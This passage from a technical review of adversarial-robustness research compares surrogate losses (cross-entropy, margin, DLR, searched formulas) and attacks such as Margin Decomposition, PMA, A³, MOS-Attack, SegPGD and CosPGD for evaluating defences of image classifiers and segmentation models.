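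In a second case, Pang and colleagues had trained a network to output a feature vector $g(x)$ and predict the class whose fixed centre $\mu_i$ is nearest. They evaluated it with cross-entropy, using the negative distances as logits. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, a gap about twice the size at which the whole cross-entropy gradient underflows in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a large constant, the old remedy for defensive distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised

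$$\|g(x') - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

for each wrong class $i$ in turn, and accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.031$ fell below 0.5%.

Squared distance suits this network because it matches the decision rule. Once the distance from the features to $\mu_i$ is less than half the smallest distance between any two centres, the network must predict class $i$. The attack also moves the features towards a wrong centre instead of away from the right one, so it can't use up its perturbation budget moving them in a direction that doesn't change the prediction. But the squared distance may not have been essential. Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise whether PGD with the ordinary logit margin would also bring accuracy close to zero.

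The effect of the loss is harder to isolate in their attack on a defence by Verma and Swami, which combines several networks whose outputs together form a binary codeword for each class. Verma and Swami's own evaluation found 57% accuracy under attack at $\epsilon = 0.031$ and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure had to be wrong, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, which limits accuracy on ten equally common classes to 10%.

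The code passed the outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax, and cross-entropy added another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and, at the same time, replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted nine classes with five restarts each and counted an attack as successful if it succeeded at any step.

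One large gap in attack success between losses came from the attack code. In 2019, Hu, Yu and colleagues tested their detector of adversarial examples at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and found that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues later found that the PGD code used in those tests stepped along the raw gradient instead of its sign. Cross-entropy's gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or smaller when a model is confident, so those steps barely changed the image, while the margin loss's gradient seldom varies by more than a factor of ten.

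The loss doesn't always need to be consistent, either. Another defence takes a majority vote of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with cross-entropy on the average of the networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, since two networks are enough to win the vote, but the attack still reduced the defence's accuracy to 1.5%.

### When one half of the margin misdirects the attack

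The margin's gradient is the sum of $\nabla_x z_r$, which raises the runner-up's logit, and $-\nabla_x z_y$, which lowers the true class's. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes models in which one term dominates the other and steers the attack in a poor direction.

Their illustration has two classes and one input value, which the attack can change by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true class's logit at a rate of 3 and the other class's logit at a rate of 1. The margin, the other logit minus the true one, therefore rises at a rate of 2, so the attack moves right until it reaches the limit, where the model is still correct. All the errors are on the left, and an attack that raised the other class's logit would have moved that way. With only two classes, switching to cross-entropy, squared error or the probability margin wouldn't help.

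To measure the problem, Ma and colleagues define the gradient imbalance ratio (GIR). It uses only the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. Let $S_1$ be the pixels where the runner-up's term is larger in size, and $S_2$ those where the true class's term is larger. Then

$$r_k = \sum_{i \in S_k} \left|\frac{\partial (z_r - z_y)}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad \text{GIR} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right).$$

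Here is a small example with four pixels.

| Pixel | Runner-up's term | True class's term | Sum | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | $r_1$ |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.8 | $r_2$ |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | $r_2$ |
| 4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | neither |

This gives $r_1 = 0.4$, $r_2 = 1.2$ and a GIR of 3. A model's GIR is the average over many images.

A weakness of GIR is that it depends partly on how a network represents its scores. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities and the margin unchanged but changes the two separate terms. Adding $-z_y(x)$, for example, makes the true class's term zero at every pixel, so no conflicts remain and the ratio is undefined. Ma and colleagues warn against using GIR to rank defences. A model trained with the MART method had a higher GIR than one trained with "sensible" adversarial training,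 but was about 11 points more robust.

### The Margin Decomposition attack

Ma and colleagues address this with their Margin Decomposition (MD) attack, which runs gradient ascent on the two terms separately, then on their sum. Each run has 100 steps.

1. The attack starts at a random point within $\epsilon$ of the image.
2. For roughly the first 20 steps, it maximises one term only. Alternate restarts use $z_r$ and $-z_y$. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and shrinks towards zero along a cosine curve.
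3. For the remaining steps, it maximises the full margin $z_r - z_y$. The step size goes back up to $2\epsilon$ and shrinks again.
4. It keeps the best point found and restarts with the other term.

Like the loss Yin and colleagues used, the runner-up's logit alone is an inconsistent loss because all the logits can rise together. MD uses it only to find a good starting point for the second stage. On a model trained with adversarial interpolation, the full attack reduced accuracy to 45.07%. Accuracy was 45.72% without the second stage and 47.08% with the stages reversed.

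Ma and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at $\epsilon = 8/255$. They call a model susceptible if MD lowered its accuracy at least two percentage points further than the best of four other untargeted attacks did. The table shows the six susceptible models, followed by a standard adversarially trained model.

| Training method | Cross-entropy | Margin | MD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
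| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 61.50% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 60.68% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Max-margin (MMA) | 47.96% | 48.10% | 43.82% | 41.51% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 50.15% | 17.32% | 16.55% |
| Standard | 45.32% | 51.49% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

On the first four models, ordinary attacks with the cross-entropy and margin losses gave robust accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but both were more than 20 points higher than under MD. Two losses can therefore agree closely while both greatly overestimate robustness. The other two models are marginal cases. JARN-AT1 qualified with a drop of 2.04 points from the best other attack, while a model with a drop of 1.96 was excluded. JARN-AT1's high accuracy under the margin attack may not be due to the loss, since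 Ma and colleagues specify five restarts for the cross-entropy attack but give no number for the margin attack.

The adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral methods all use label smoothing, which trains the model to give some probability to the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this evens out the wrong classes' logits and makes them vary less with the image, so that the true class's term dominates. They tested this by training networks with and without label smoothing.

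| Training | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by 10.9 and 5.8 points but did not improve robustness against MD. This is good evidence that label smoothing can inflate the robustness measured with PGD. For the sensible, MMA and JARN-AT1 models, Ma and colleagues offer explanations but no similar experiment.

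### Loss, step size or restarts

Restarts had solved the problem for logit pairing, but they didn't solve it here. On 1,000 images, the adversarial interpolation model still had 70.70% accuracy after 100 runs of 400 steps. The usual warning signs of gradient masking were also missing. On the four worst-affected models, PGD beat a single-step attack and succeeded on every image when the budget was unlimited, and 100,000 random samples around each of 1,000 images found no errors that PGD had missed.

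A more serious complication is that MD's step size starts at $2\epsilon$, whereas the PGD attack it was compared with used a fixed step of $\epsilon/10$. In Croce and Hein's tests, moving from the smaller step to the larger one lowered a bilateral model's accuracy under the margin loss by about seven percentage points. A similar effect here would explain about a third of MD's advantage on the bilateral model. The five models on which DLR clearly beat the margin loss in Croce and Hein's tests came from the first four methods in the results table, so the margin loss in particular seems to work poorly on these models.

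Two other experiments give better evidence that the loss itself matters. In one, Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with the same step size for every loss. Maximising the runner-up's logit alone caused more errors than maximising the whole margin on the four worst-affected models, but fewer on the standard model.

The other used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs at random nearby points. Switching SPSA to MD's two-stage losses, with the same number of iterations and samples, raised its success rate from 24.8% to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation, from 28.2% to 45.6% on feature scattering and from 37.9% to 48.8% on the sensible model.

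Targeted losses are another remedy besides splitting the margin. On the adversarial interpolation model, a version of MD that targets each class reduced accuracy to 37.54%, and APGD with targeted DLR reduced it to 37.53%. AutoAttack, which includes targeted DLR, reduced accuracy further than untargeted MD on all 17 models, though it uses far more computation.

### Searching for the loss automatically

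Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents A³, a tool that automates part of the work. A³ first looks for layers of the network to remove or approximate. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination is left. It usually builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one for the images on which the earlier attacks failed.

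The tool can choose among cross-entropy, the margin (which Yao and colleagues call hinge), DLR, a distance between logits, and "L1", which is the negative of the true class's score. Most losses can use logits or probabilities, and each can be untargeted, targeted or the difference between the two. The first attack in the sequence used the margin for nine of the 24 defences, L1 for six, DLR for five and cross-entropy for two. For the other two, the tool chose FAB, which has its own objective.

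Grouping these losses by what they maximise is clearer than grouping them by name, because some losses with different names are equivalent. L1 on probabilities maximises $-p_y$, whose gradient is always a positive multiple of cross-entropy's. The difference form of L1 is a targeted margin, the target's score minus the true class's, and the difference form of cross-entropy reduces to the same margin on the logits.

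| Objective of the first attack | Defences |
|---|---|
| Margin, on logits or probabilities | 13 |
| DLR | 5 |
| Targeted cross-entropy or equivalent | 2 |
| Untargeted cross-entropy or equivalent | 1 |
| Target's logit alone | 1 |
| FAB's own objective | 2 |

Untargeted cross-entropy, the usual default, ranked first on only one of 24 defences. The counts don't measure how much better the chosen losses were, because the top candidates in a search often perform almost equally well and sampling noise can affect which one ranks first. When Yao and colleagues restricted the search to untargeted cross-entropy and L1, the search's average score on one group of nine models fell by 3.0%.

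A³ found at least three percentage points more errors than AutoAttack on ten of the 24 defences. On the five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the two differed by at most 0.08 points. The large gains were on defences that use detectors, randomness or components that obscure the gradient, and A³ usually changed more than the loss to achieve them. For example, on a detector-based defence by Stutz and colleagues, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 77.64%, while a sequence of eight attacks found by A³ reduced it to 26.87%. A³'s shorter sequence of three attacks, which reduced accuracy to 39.54%, combined a margin loss on the probabilities with Square Attack using the DLR loss.

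Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack by hand that reduced the accuracy of the detector by Hu, Yu and colleagues to 0%. A³ reduced it to 3.07% and AutoAttack to 6.25%. A³'s search selected PGD with the target's probability as its loss. Yao and colleagues describe this as a relatively weak attack that worked because it didn't make the model overconfident, since overconfidence would have triggered the detector.

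## Using several losses in one attack

Cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR each beat the other two on some models. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* claims that no single surrogate loss is reliable enough to use alone. An attack can switch from one loss to another partway through a run. It can also use the losses in separate runs and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds, as AutoAttack does. Or it can combine the losses into a single objective and use that at every step.

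### Switching losses during a run

The claim is based on experiments with 25 RobustBench models: 15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. All are residual networks with defences against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Each attack takes 100 sign steps of size $\epsilon/4$ from the unaltered image, with no restarts. In the two-loss version, the first 50 steps maximise one loss, and the last 50 start where those ended and maximise the other.

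On the CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy followed by the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than the better of the two losses alone. For cross-entropy followed by DLR, the same comparison gave a gain of 1.39 points. The two sequences reached robust accuracies within 0.09 points of each other on all 25 models, so the gain is larger with DLR only because DLR alone is weaker than the margin loss. On CIFAR-100, the average gains were 0.81 points with the margin loss and 1.19 with DLR. On ImageNet, they were 2.08 and 2.29.

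By contrast, switching from the margin loss to DLR ended within 0.06 points of the better single loss on every model. The two losses move the input in similar directions, so switching between them achieves little.

The same paper compares several ways of using cross-entropy and the margin in a 100-step attack. The table shows the results averaged over the 15 CIFAR-10 models.

| Use of the 100 steps | Mean robust accuracy |
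|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 58.47% |
| Margin only | 56.95% |
| Better of the two for each model | 56.85% |
| Weighted sum, two choices of weights | 57.09%, 56.87% |
| 50 steps of margin, then 50 of cross-entropy | 56.20% |
| Separate runs of 50 steps | 56.08% |
| 50 steps of cross-entropy, then 50 of margin | 55.80% |

Running the attack separately with each loss accounts for 0.77 points of the 1.05-point gain, so most of the benefit comes from trying both losses. Starting the margin-loss run where the cross-entropy run stopped adds the other 0.28 points. The weighted sums did no better than using the better single loss for each model.

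There is no control that runs the same loss twice for 50 steps from different random starts, but other results suggest that the second run would gain little. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) ran APGD with cross-entropy for 50 steps on 17 models, and going from one run to five lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.27 points. In the GAMA ablation, five full runs instead of one gained 0.34 points with cross-entropy and 0.12 with the margin. Switching losses gained more than these extra runs did, without adding any steps.

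A linear example from *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* suggests why cross-entropy should come first. The logits are

$$z_1 = 0.3x_1 - 0.3x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - 0.01x_2, \qquad z_3 = -0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2,$$

and the input is $(-0.45, -0.8)$, with class 1 as the true class. Class 2 is the runner-up, slightly ahead of class 3, but an $\ell_2$ attack can raise class 3 against class 1 much faster. The margin aims at class 2 and gets stuck at the edge of the allowed region. Cross-entropy gives the two wrong classes similar weight, which takes it towards class 3.

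With the numbers as printed, the stated budget of 0.4 is too small for any attack to succeed, because reaching class 3 takes a move of about 0.5. At a budget of 0.6, the example works as described. A single cross-entropy step longer than about 0.08 makes class 3 the runner-up, and the margin loss can then be used to complete the attack.

### One cross-entropy step in APGD

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) uses cross-entropy only in APGD's initialisation, which computes the loss and gradient at the starting point. Every later gradient comes from DLR. The table gives the paper's results for a CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet at $\epsilon = 8/255$, with 100 steps and one run.

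| APGD variant | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.06% | 213 s |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 43.01% | 215 s |
| DLR | 39.59% | 216 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 39.00% | 215 s |
| Cross-entropy, extra step, then DLR | 38.94% | 215 s |
| Targeted DLR | 38.81% | 1,241 s |

The hybrid attack, which starts with cross-entropy, closes about three quarters of the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR and takes roughly a sixth as long as the targeted attack. It beat ordinary DLR by 0.18 to 1.10 points on all 12 models in the study. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave both attacks five restarts on four of those models, the hybrid still led by 0.21 to 0.99 points, so restarting DLR didn't find the same errors.

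The extra step is a short stage before the DLR steps. It takes the class with the tenth-highest logit as $t$ and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss,

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

While the true class leads, the derivative with respect to $z_y$ is negative, even though $z_y$ is positive in the numerator. This follows from the quotient rule, because $z_y$ is also in the denominator and class $t$ trails by more than the third and fourth classes do. The stage therefore lowers the logits of the true class and class $t$ and raises those of the third and fourth classes. Ordinary DLR pushes the third class down and ignores the fourth, so this may send the search towards classes it would otherwise miss. The stage ends when the choice of $t$ becomes stable. The stage gained 0.06 points on the CIFAR-100 model above, or six images, and between 0.03 and 0.41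 points across the 12 models.

One cross-entropy step in 100 helps a surprising amount, and the step's direction may not be the only reason. APGD records the highest loss so far and returns to that point whenever it halves the step size. Al-Najjar and Jelasity say they left the rest of APGD unchanged. If so, the first recorded loss is a cross-entropy value, which is positive, and no later point could exceed it until the attack had succeeded, because DLR is negative at every correctly classified point.

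APGD would then find no improvement at its checkpoints. It would halve the step size at least at every second checkpoint and return to the starting point each time, so one long search would become several shorter ones. These shorter searches could find extra errors even if the direction of the cross-entropy step made no difference.

Reversing the order gives some evidence that direction matters. The record starts with a negative DLR value, which the first cross-entropy value immediately replaces, so the record soon works normally. A single DLR step still lowered accuracy from 44.06% to 43.01%, which is plausible because APGD's first step is so large. Fixed-step PGD keeps no such record, and it also gained from starting with cross-entropy, although it spent 50 steps on it.

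Neither result rules out an effect of the record when cross-entropy comes first. The paper does not report either of two direct tests for this effect. One would discard the cross-entropy value after the first step and let DLR start a new record. The other would use DLR throughout but start the record at an artificially high value.

The hybrid is more useful as a low-compute attack on its own than as part of a larger set of attacks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing untargeted DLR with it in AutoAttack. But when they pooled each untargeted attack with targeted APGD, using the hybrid instead of DLR changed accuracy by at most 0.12 points, and that largest change made the combined attack weaker.

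### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues' Probability Margin Attack (PMA) keeps the two stages and step-size schedule of the Margin Decomposition attack but replaces logits with probabilities. For the first 25 of 100 steps, PMA maximises either $-p_y$ or the runner-up's probability $p_r$, alternating between them from run to run. For the other 75, it maximises the probability margin $p_r - p_y$.

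The standard version of PMA has only one run. In the published algorithm, the first stage of that run uses the loss $-p_y$, which is equivalent to cross-entropy when the attack takes sign steps. PMA is therefore another attack that begins with cross-entropy and ends with a margin loss.

On the 29 leading models that Xie and colleagues used to compare single losses, robust accuracy averaged 0.12 points higher under PMA than under AutoAttack, and the two never differed by more than 0.37 points. They say that PMA beat AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but in their figures it won on two and tied on the third. They put PMA's running time at 3% of AutoAttack's, based on one ImageNet model on which PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328.

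PMA left accuracy 0.52 to 1.06 points lower than plain PGD with the probability margin did. This difference can't all be attributed to the first stage, because PMA also changes the step sizes. Margin Decomposition is a cleaner comparison because it had the same two stages and number of steps. Using probabilities instead of logits lowered accuracy on all 29 models, by 0.01 to 0.55 points.

Splitting the same 100 steps across restarts made PMA weaker. On six models, two runs of 50 steps left accuracy 0.01 to 0.08 points higher than one 100-step run, and five runs of 20 steps left it 0.23 to 0.46 points higher. Two runs also let PMA use both versions of the first stage, but this didn't make up for the shorter search.

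### Adding more attacks

Xie and colleagues then tested which other attacks could find errors that PMA had missed on the ten CIFAR-10 models. Adding PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 points. Targeted APGD with DLR was the most useful addition. It lowered accuracy by 0.05 to 0.23 points on nine models and by 0.52 on the tenth, which they list as "Mixing" (a label they also use for an ImageNet model). On all 29 models in the study, PMA and targeted APGD together lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and they report that this took a quarter of the time.

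The largest ensemble, which added 16 attacks to PMA, lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.18 points more than AutoAttack on nine of the CIFAR-10 models and by 0.99 points more on "Mixing". Compared with PMA alone, the extra attacks lowered accuracy by 0.10 to 0.28 points on the nine models and by 1.36 points on "Mixing". On most models, this is a small improvement for up to about 40 times as many steps.

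There is no comparison with 40 full PMA runs from different starting points, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from different losses and how much from repeated attempts. The result on "Mixing" does show that an attack that needs little compute can come very close to AutoAttack on nine models and still miss many more errors on a tenth.

### Finding one better loss

Losses outside the usual three provide a harder test of the claim that no single loss is enough. Xie and colleagues compared one such loss, MIFPE, with loss alternation, running PGD for 100 steps with each. On 28 of the 29 models, MIFPE ended within 0.19 points of alternation and was sometimes ahead. The exception was the ImageNet "Mixing" model, where alternation left accuracy 3.24 points lower than MIFPE did. MIFPE had also lost to the probability margin on that model.

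Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, searched for better losses automatically using genetic programming. This method represents each formula as a tree, keeps the candidates that perform best, and produces new ones by swapping branches and making random changes. They built the formulas from the logits, the one-hot label, the constants 0 and 1, and 12 operations such as addition, the exponential, the maximum and softmax. They scored each formula by the error rate that ten-step PGD achieved with it on 1,000 images.

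On ten models, the best formula from the search lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the best attack using cross-entropy, the margin or DLR. Xia and colleagues had searched on those same models, so they also tested simplified versions of five formulas on seven new models. They used PGD and APGD at three budgets, and only three of the 210 results were worse than the best result from the usual losses.

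One of the simplified formulas is

$$L = \exp\left(-\max_i\, \operatorname{softmax}\big(z + 2\operatorname{softmax}(5z)\big)_i\right).$$

The loss $L$ doesn't depend on the true label. Maximising $L$ reduces the lead of whichever class is ahead, which is the true class until the attack succeeds. After that, maximising $L$ reduces the wrong class's lead, so the attack should check for success at every step, not only at the end.

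The searched formula also changes how it divides its upward push between the wrong classes as the true logit falls. In the three-class example with logits (4, 2, 1), the runner-up gets 73% of this push under both the formula and cross-entropy. If the true logit falls to 2.2, the runner-up's share stays at 73% under cross-entropy but rises to 96% under the formula. The formula therefore shifts from behaving roughly like cross-entropy to behaving roughly like a margin loss as the image nears the decision boundary, without a scheduled switch.

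Three of the new models also appear in the alternation experiments. The table shows how much further each method lowered accuracy than the better of two baseline losses, cross-entropy and margin, in the same paper's 100-step PGD tests.

| Model's creators | Cross-entropy, then DLR | Searched formula |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 0.86 points | 0.80 points |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 2.02 points | 1.74 points |
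| Hendrycks and colleagues | 1.24 points | 1.34 points |

The gains are similar, although the papers used different code. Together with the MIFPE results, they suggest that one well-chosen loss can provide much of the gain from switching losses. The original claim holds better for the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses than for surrogate losses in general.

With 100 formulas in each of 50 generations, the search needs up to 50 million gradient computations, the same number as 50 full runs of a 100-step attack on 10,000 images. Of 90 searches across six models, 65 found a formula better than the best usual loss. For testing a single model, running more attacks is probably a better use of the computation. The search is easier to justify when other people can reuse the formula on new models.

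### Optimising losses jointly

Guo and colleagues reused four of these searched formulas in MOS-Attack. Their attack optimises eight losses together: the four formulas, cross-entropy, the margin, DLR and a modified cross-entropy. It tracks $K$ altered copies of the image at once. With $f_i(\delta_k)$ as the value of loss $i$ for perturbation $k$, and $m$ losses in total, it maximises

$$g = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu} \right)^{-1}.$$

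The inner sum acts as a smooth maximum, selecting the copy that does best on each loss. The outer sum acts as a smooth minimum, giving the most weight to the loss with the lowest value. The constant $\mu$ controls the smoothing. With one copy, $g$ is a smooth minimum of the losses, and each loss has a weight proportional to $e^{-f_i/\mu}$.

Those weights depend on the scale of each loss. DLR lies between −1 and 0 on a correctly classified image, cross-entropy is positive, and one of the searched formulas never falls below $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The published objective doesn't put the losses on a common scale, so the searched formula would have almost no influence unless $\mu$ is very large.

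The table shows robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, with 50 steps for every run or copy.

| Losses | Method | Runs or copies | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | APGD | 1 | 68.57% |
| Cross-entropy | APGD | 5 | 68.38% |
| Cross-entropy, margin, DLR | Joint | 1 | 68.81% |
| Cross-entropy, margin, DLR | Joint | 3 | 68.53% |
| Three searched formulas | Joint | 1 | 66.49% |
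| Three searched formulas | Joint | 3 | 66.40% |
| All eight | Joint | 1 | 66.67% |
| All eight | Joint | 5 | 66.49% |
| All eight | Separate APGD runs | 8 | 66.50% |

The choice of losses mattered more than their number. With one copy, optimising the three usual losses jointly was less effective than using cross-entropy alone on all four models where Guo and colleagues tried it. Weighted sums of cross-entropy and the margin were also disappointing, although the same losses worked well in sequence. The three searched formulas did better with one copy than all eight losses did.

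On all 17 models, the eight-loss attack with five copies came within 0.20 points of the separate runs, so its main benefit was needing five copies instead of eight runs. It is unclear whether joint optimisation beats the best single loss, because the paper describes the separate runs as an ensemble but lists one best loss beside each result. The separate-run figures could be for all eight runs pooled or for that loss alone. The best loss was a searched formula on every model.

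Guo and colleagues also pooled 40 APGD runs, five for each loss, on the 12 CIFAR-10 models. This lowered accuracy by only 0.27 to 0.76 points more than a single joint run did.

Two CIFAR-10 models appear in both this study and the alternation experiments. Alternation switched between cross-entropy, the margin and DLR over 100 steps, while the eight-loss attack used five copies, or 250 steps in total. On a network by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, alternation left 57.74% accuracy and the eight-loss attack left 57.77%. On a network by Sehwag and colleagues, alternation left 56.06% and the eight-loss attack left 55.82%. Alternation was therefore about as effective on the first model and left accuracy 0.24 percentage points higher on the second, with less than half as many steps.

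## Attacks where one perturbation must change many predictions

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or sky, to every pixel of a photograph. A graph neural network can classify every node of a graph at once, such as every paper in a citation network. An attack on either model has one perturbation budget but may have thousands of predictions to change. The usual method is to maximize the sum of the losses over all predictions.

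The length of each prediction's gradient therefore matters even when the attack takes sign steps, because it determines the prediction's weight in the sum and so can change the sign of the total.

### An example with three pixels

Suppose a segmentation model has two classes and an image has three pixels. A pixel's margin is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's. The model is badly wrong about pixel A, with a margin of 4, narrowly right about pixel B, with a margin of −0.5, and confidently right about pixel C, with a margin of −4. The table shows how fast each pixel's loss rises as its margin rises. Masked cross-entropy counts only the pixels that the model still classifies correctly. The tanh margin loss applies the hyperbolic tangent to the margin, which keeps the result between −1 and 1.

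| Loss | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.982 | 0.378 | 0.018 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.378 | 0.018 |
| Tanh margin | 0.001 | 0.786 | 0.001 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to pixel A, where the attack has nothing left to gain. If raising one input value by 1 raises A's margin by 1, lowers B's by 1 and leaves C's unchanged, the derivative of total cross-entropy with respect to that value is 0.982 − 0.378. This is positive, so the attack raises the input value, which makes B harder to misclassify. The other two losses have negative derivatives, so an attack using either of them lowers the input value.

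Lowering the value by 0.6 makes the prediction at B wrong and leaves A wrong, yet total cross-entropy falls from 4.51 to 4.20. Raising it by 0.6 increases the total to 4.92 but causes no new errors.

*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports the same imbalance in trained networks, with pixels that were already wrong dominating the total loss during attacks. Segmentation attacks also need many steps. On one adversarially trained network, PGD with cross-entropy reduced the mean intersection over union (mIoU) to 28.46% after 10 steps and 10.51% after 100. For each class, this metric divides the number of pixels correctly given that label by the number that belong to the class, receive its label or both, then averages the results over the classes.

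### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD splits the total cross-entropy into two parts and changes their weights during the attack:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\sum_{\text{correct}} L_a + \lambda \sum_{\text{wrong}} L_a, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $a$ runs over the pixels, $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. The first step ignores the wrong pixels, and by the last step both groups count almost equally.

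The wrong pixels regain weight because, if the attack ignored them throughout, later steps might make some of them correct again. Gu and colleagues found that the linear schedule worked better than a fixed $\lambda$, including $\lambda = 0$, and that two curved schedules did about as well. However, the original problem returns late in the attack. If the logits in the three-pixel example stayed the same, SegPGD would start moving the input value the wrong way after about 56% of the steps.

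*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces this schedule with a continuous weight. It multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the pixel's predicted probabilities and its one-hot label, which equals $p_y/\|p\|_2$. In the example, the weight is 0.02 at A, 0.86 at B and almost 1 at C. CosPGD does not need a yes-or-no test of correctness, so it also works for tasks such as optical flow, which estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames.

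The published formula differentiates the cosine weight along with the loss. For a two-class pixel, the weighted loss is highest when the true class has a probability of about 41%, and it falls as the error becomes more confident. The attack would therefore pull confidently misclassified pixels back towards the decision boundary, though not across it. Treating the cosine as a constant when computing each gradient would avoid this.

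With 100 steps at $\epsilon \approx 8/255$, PGD reduced the mIoU of an ordinary DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost 0%. In one image, PGD and SegPGD changed most of the predicted labels to a class that was present, so the predictions in that class's region stayed correct. CosPGD changed those predictions as well.

These figures aren't comparable between papers. Gu and colleagues report 2.85% under PGD for their own DeepLabV3, using the same dataset, budget, step size and number of steps as the CosPGD experiment. The two PGD results differ by about as much as PGD and SegPGD do within the CosPGD experiment.

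### A conflicting comparison

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) found the opposite order in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. With 300 steps each, SegPGD reduced pixel accuracy more than CosPGD did in all 18 combinations of model and perturbation budget, including those with an ordinary network.

The two papers may not have tested the same CosPGD. Agnihotri and colleagues compute the cosine from softmax probabilities. Croce and colleagues had no published code to use, so they wrote their own version, which they describe as applying a sigmoid to each logit separately. For a two-class pixel with logits of 5 for the true class and 9 for the other, the softmax weight is 0.02. It rises to almost 1 if the logits are swapped, which makes the prediction correct. The sigmoid weights for the same two cases are 0.70 and 0.71, so they barely distinguish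 a misclassified pixel from a correct one. If Croce and colleagues' code used this formula, it would have behaved much like plain PGD on such pixels.

### Three losses for segmentation

Croce and colleagues propose three losses of their own. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, a measure of distance between distributions that has an upper limit. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $i$ is

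$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y \log\!\left(\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}\right)(t_i - p_i),$$

where $t$ is the one-hot label. The factor $p_y$ makes the gradient vanish as a pixel becomes confidently wrong. In the three-pixel example, the weights are 0.036, 0.113 and 0.006, so B counts about three times as much as A.

The second loss is masked cross-entropy. The third, balanced masked cross-entropy, also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its true class. It targets mIoU, which can't be optimised one image at a time because it depends on the whole test set. A class's intersection over union never exceeds the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly, so lowering that share for each class lowers an upper bound on mIoU.

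Masking conflicts with the way APGD measures progress. When B becomes misclassified in the example, total masked cross-entropy drops from 0.49 to 0.02, which APGD would treat as a setback. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when computing the gradient and measure progress with ordinary cross-entropy, which can also fall when the attack causes a new error.

The table gives their results for an adversarially trained network on PASCAL VOC, as pixel accuracy followed by mIoU. The last row is SEA (Semantic Ensemble Attack), which combines their three attacks.

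| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0% / 65.6% | 77.8% / 47.3% | 56.6% / 26.4% |
| SegPGD | 88.7% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 41.4% | 45.3% / 15.8% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7% / 64.9% | 73.9% / 41.3% | 38.6% / 15.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 40.6% | 31.5% / 10.3% |
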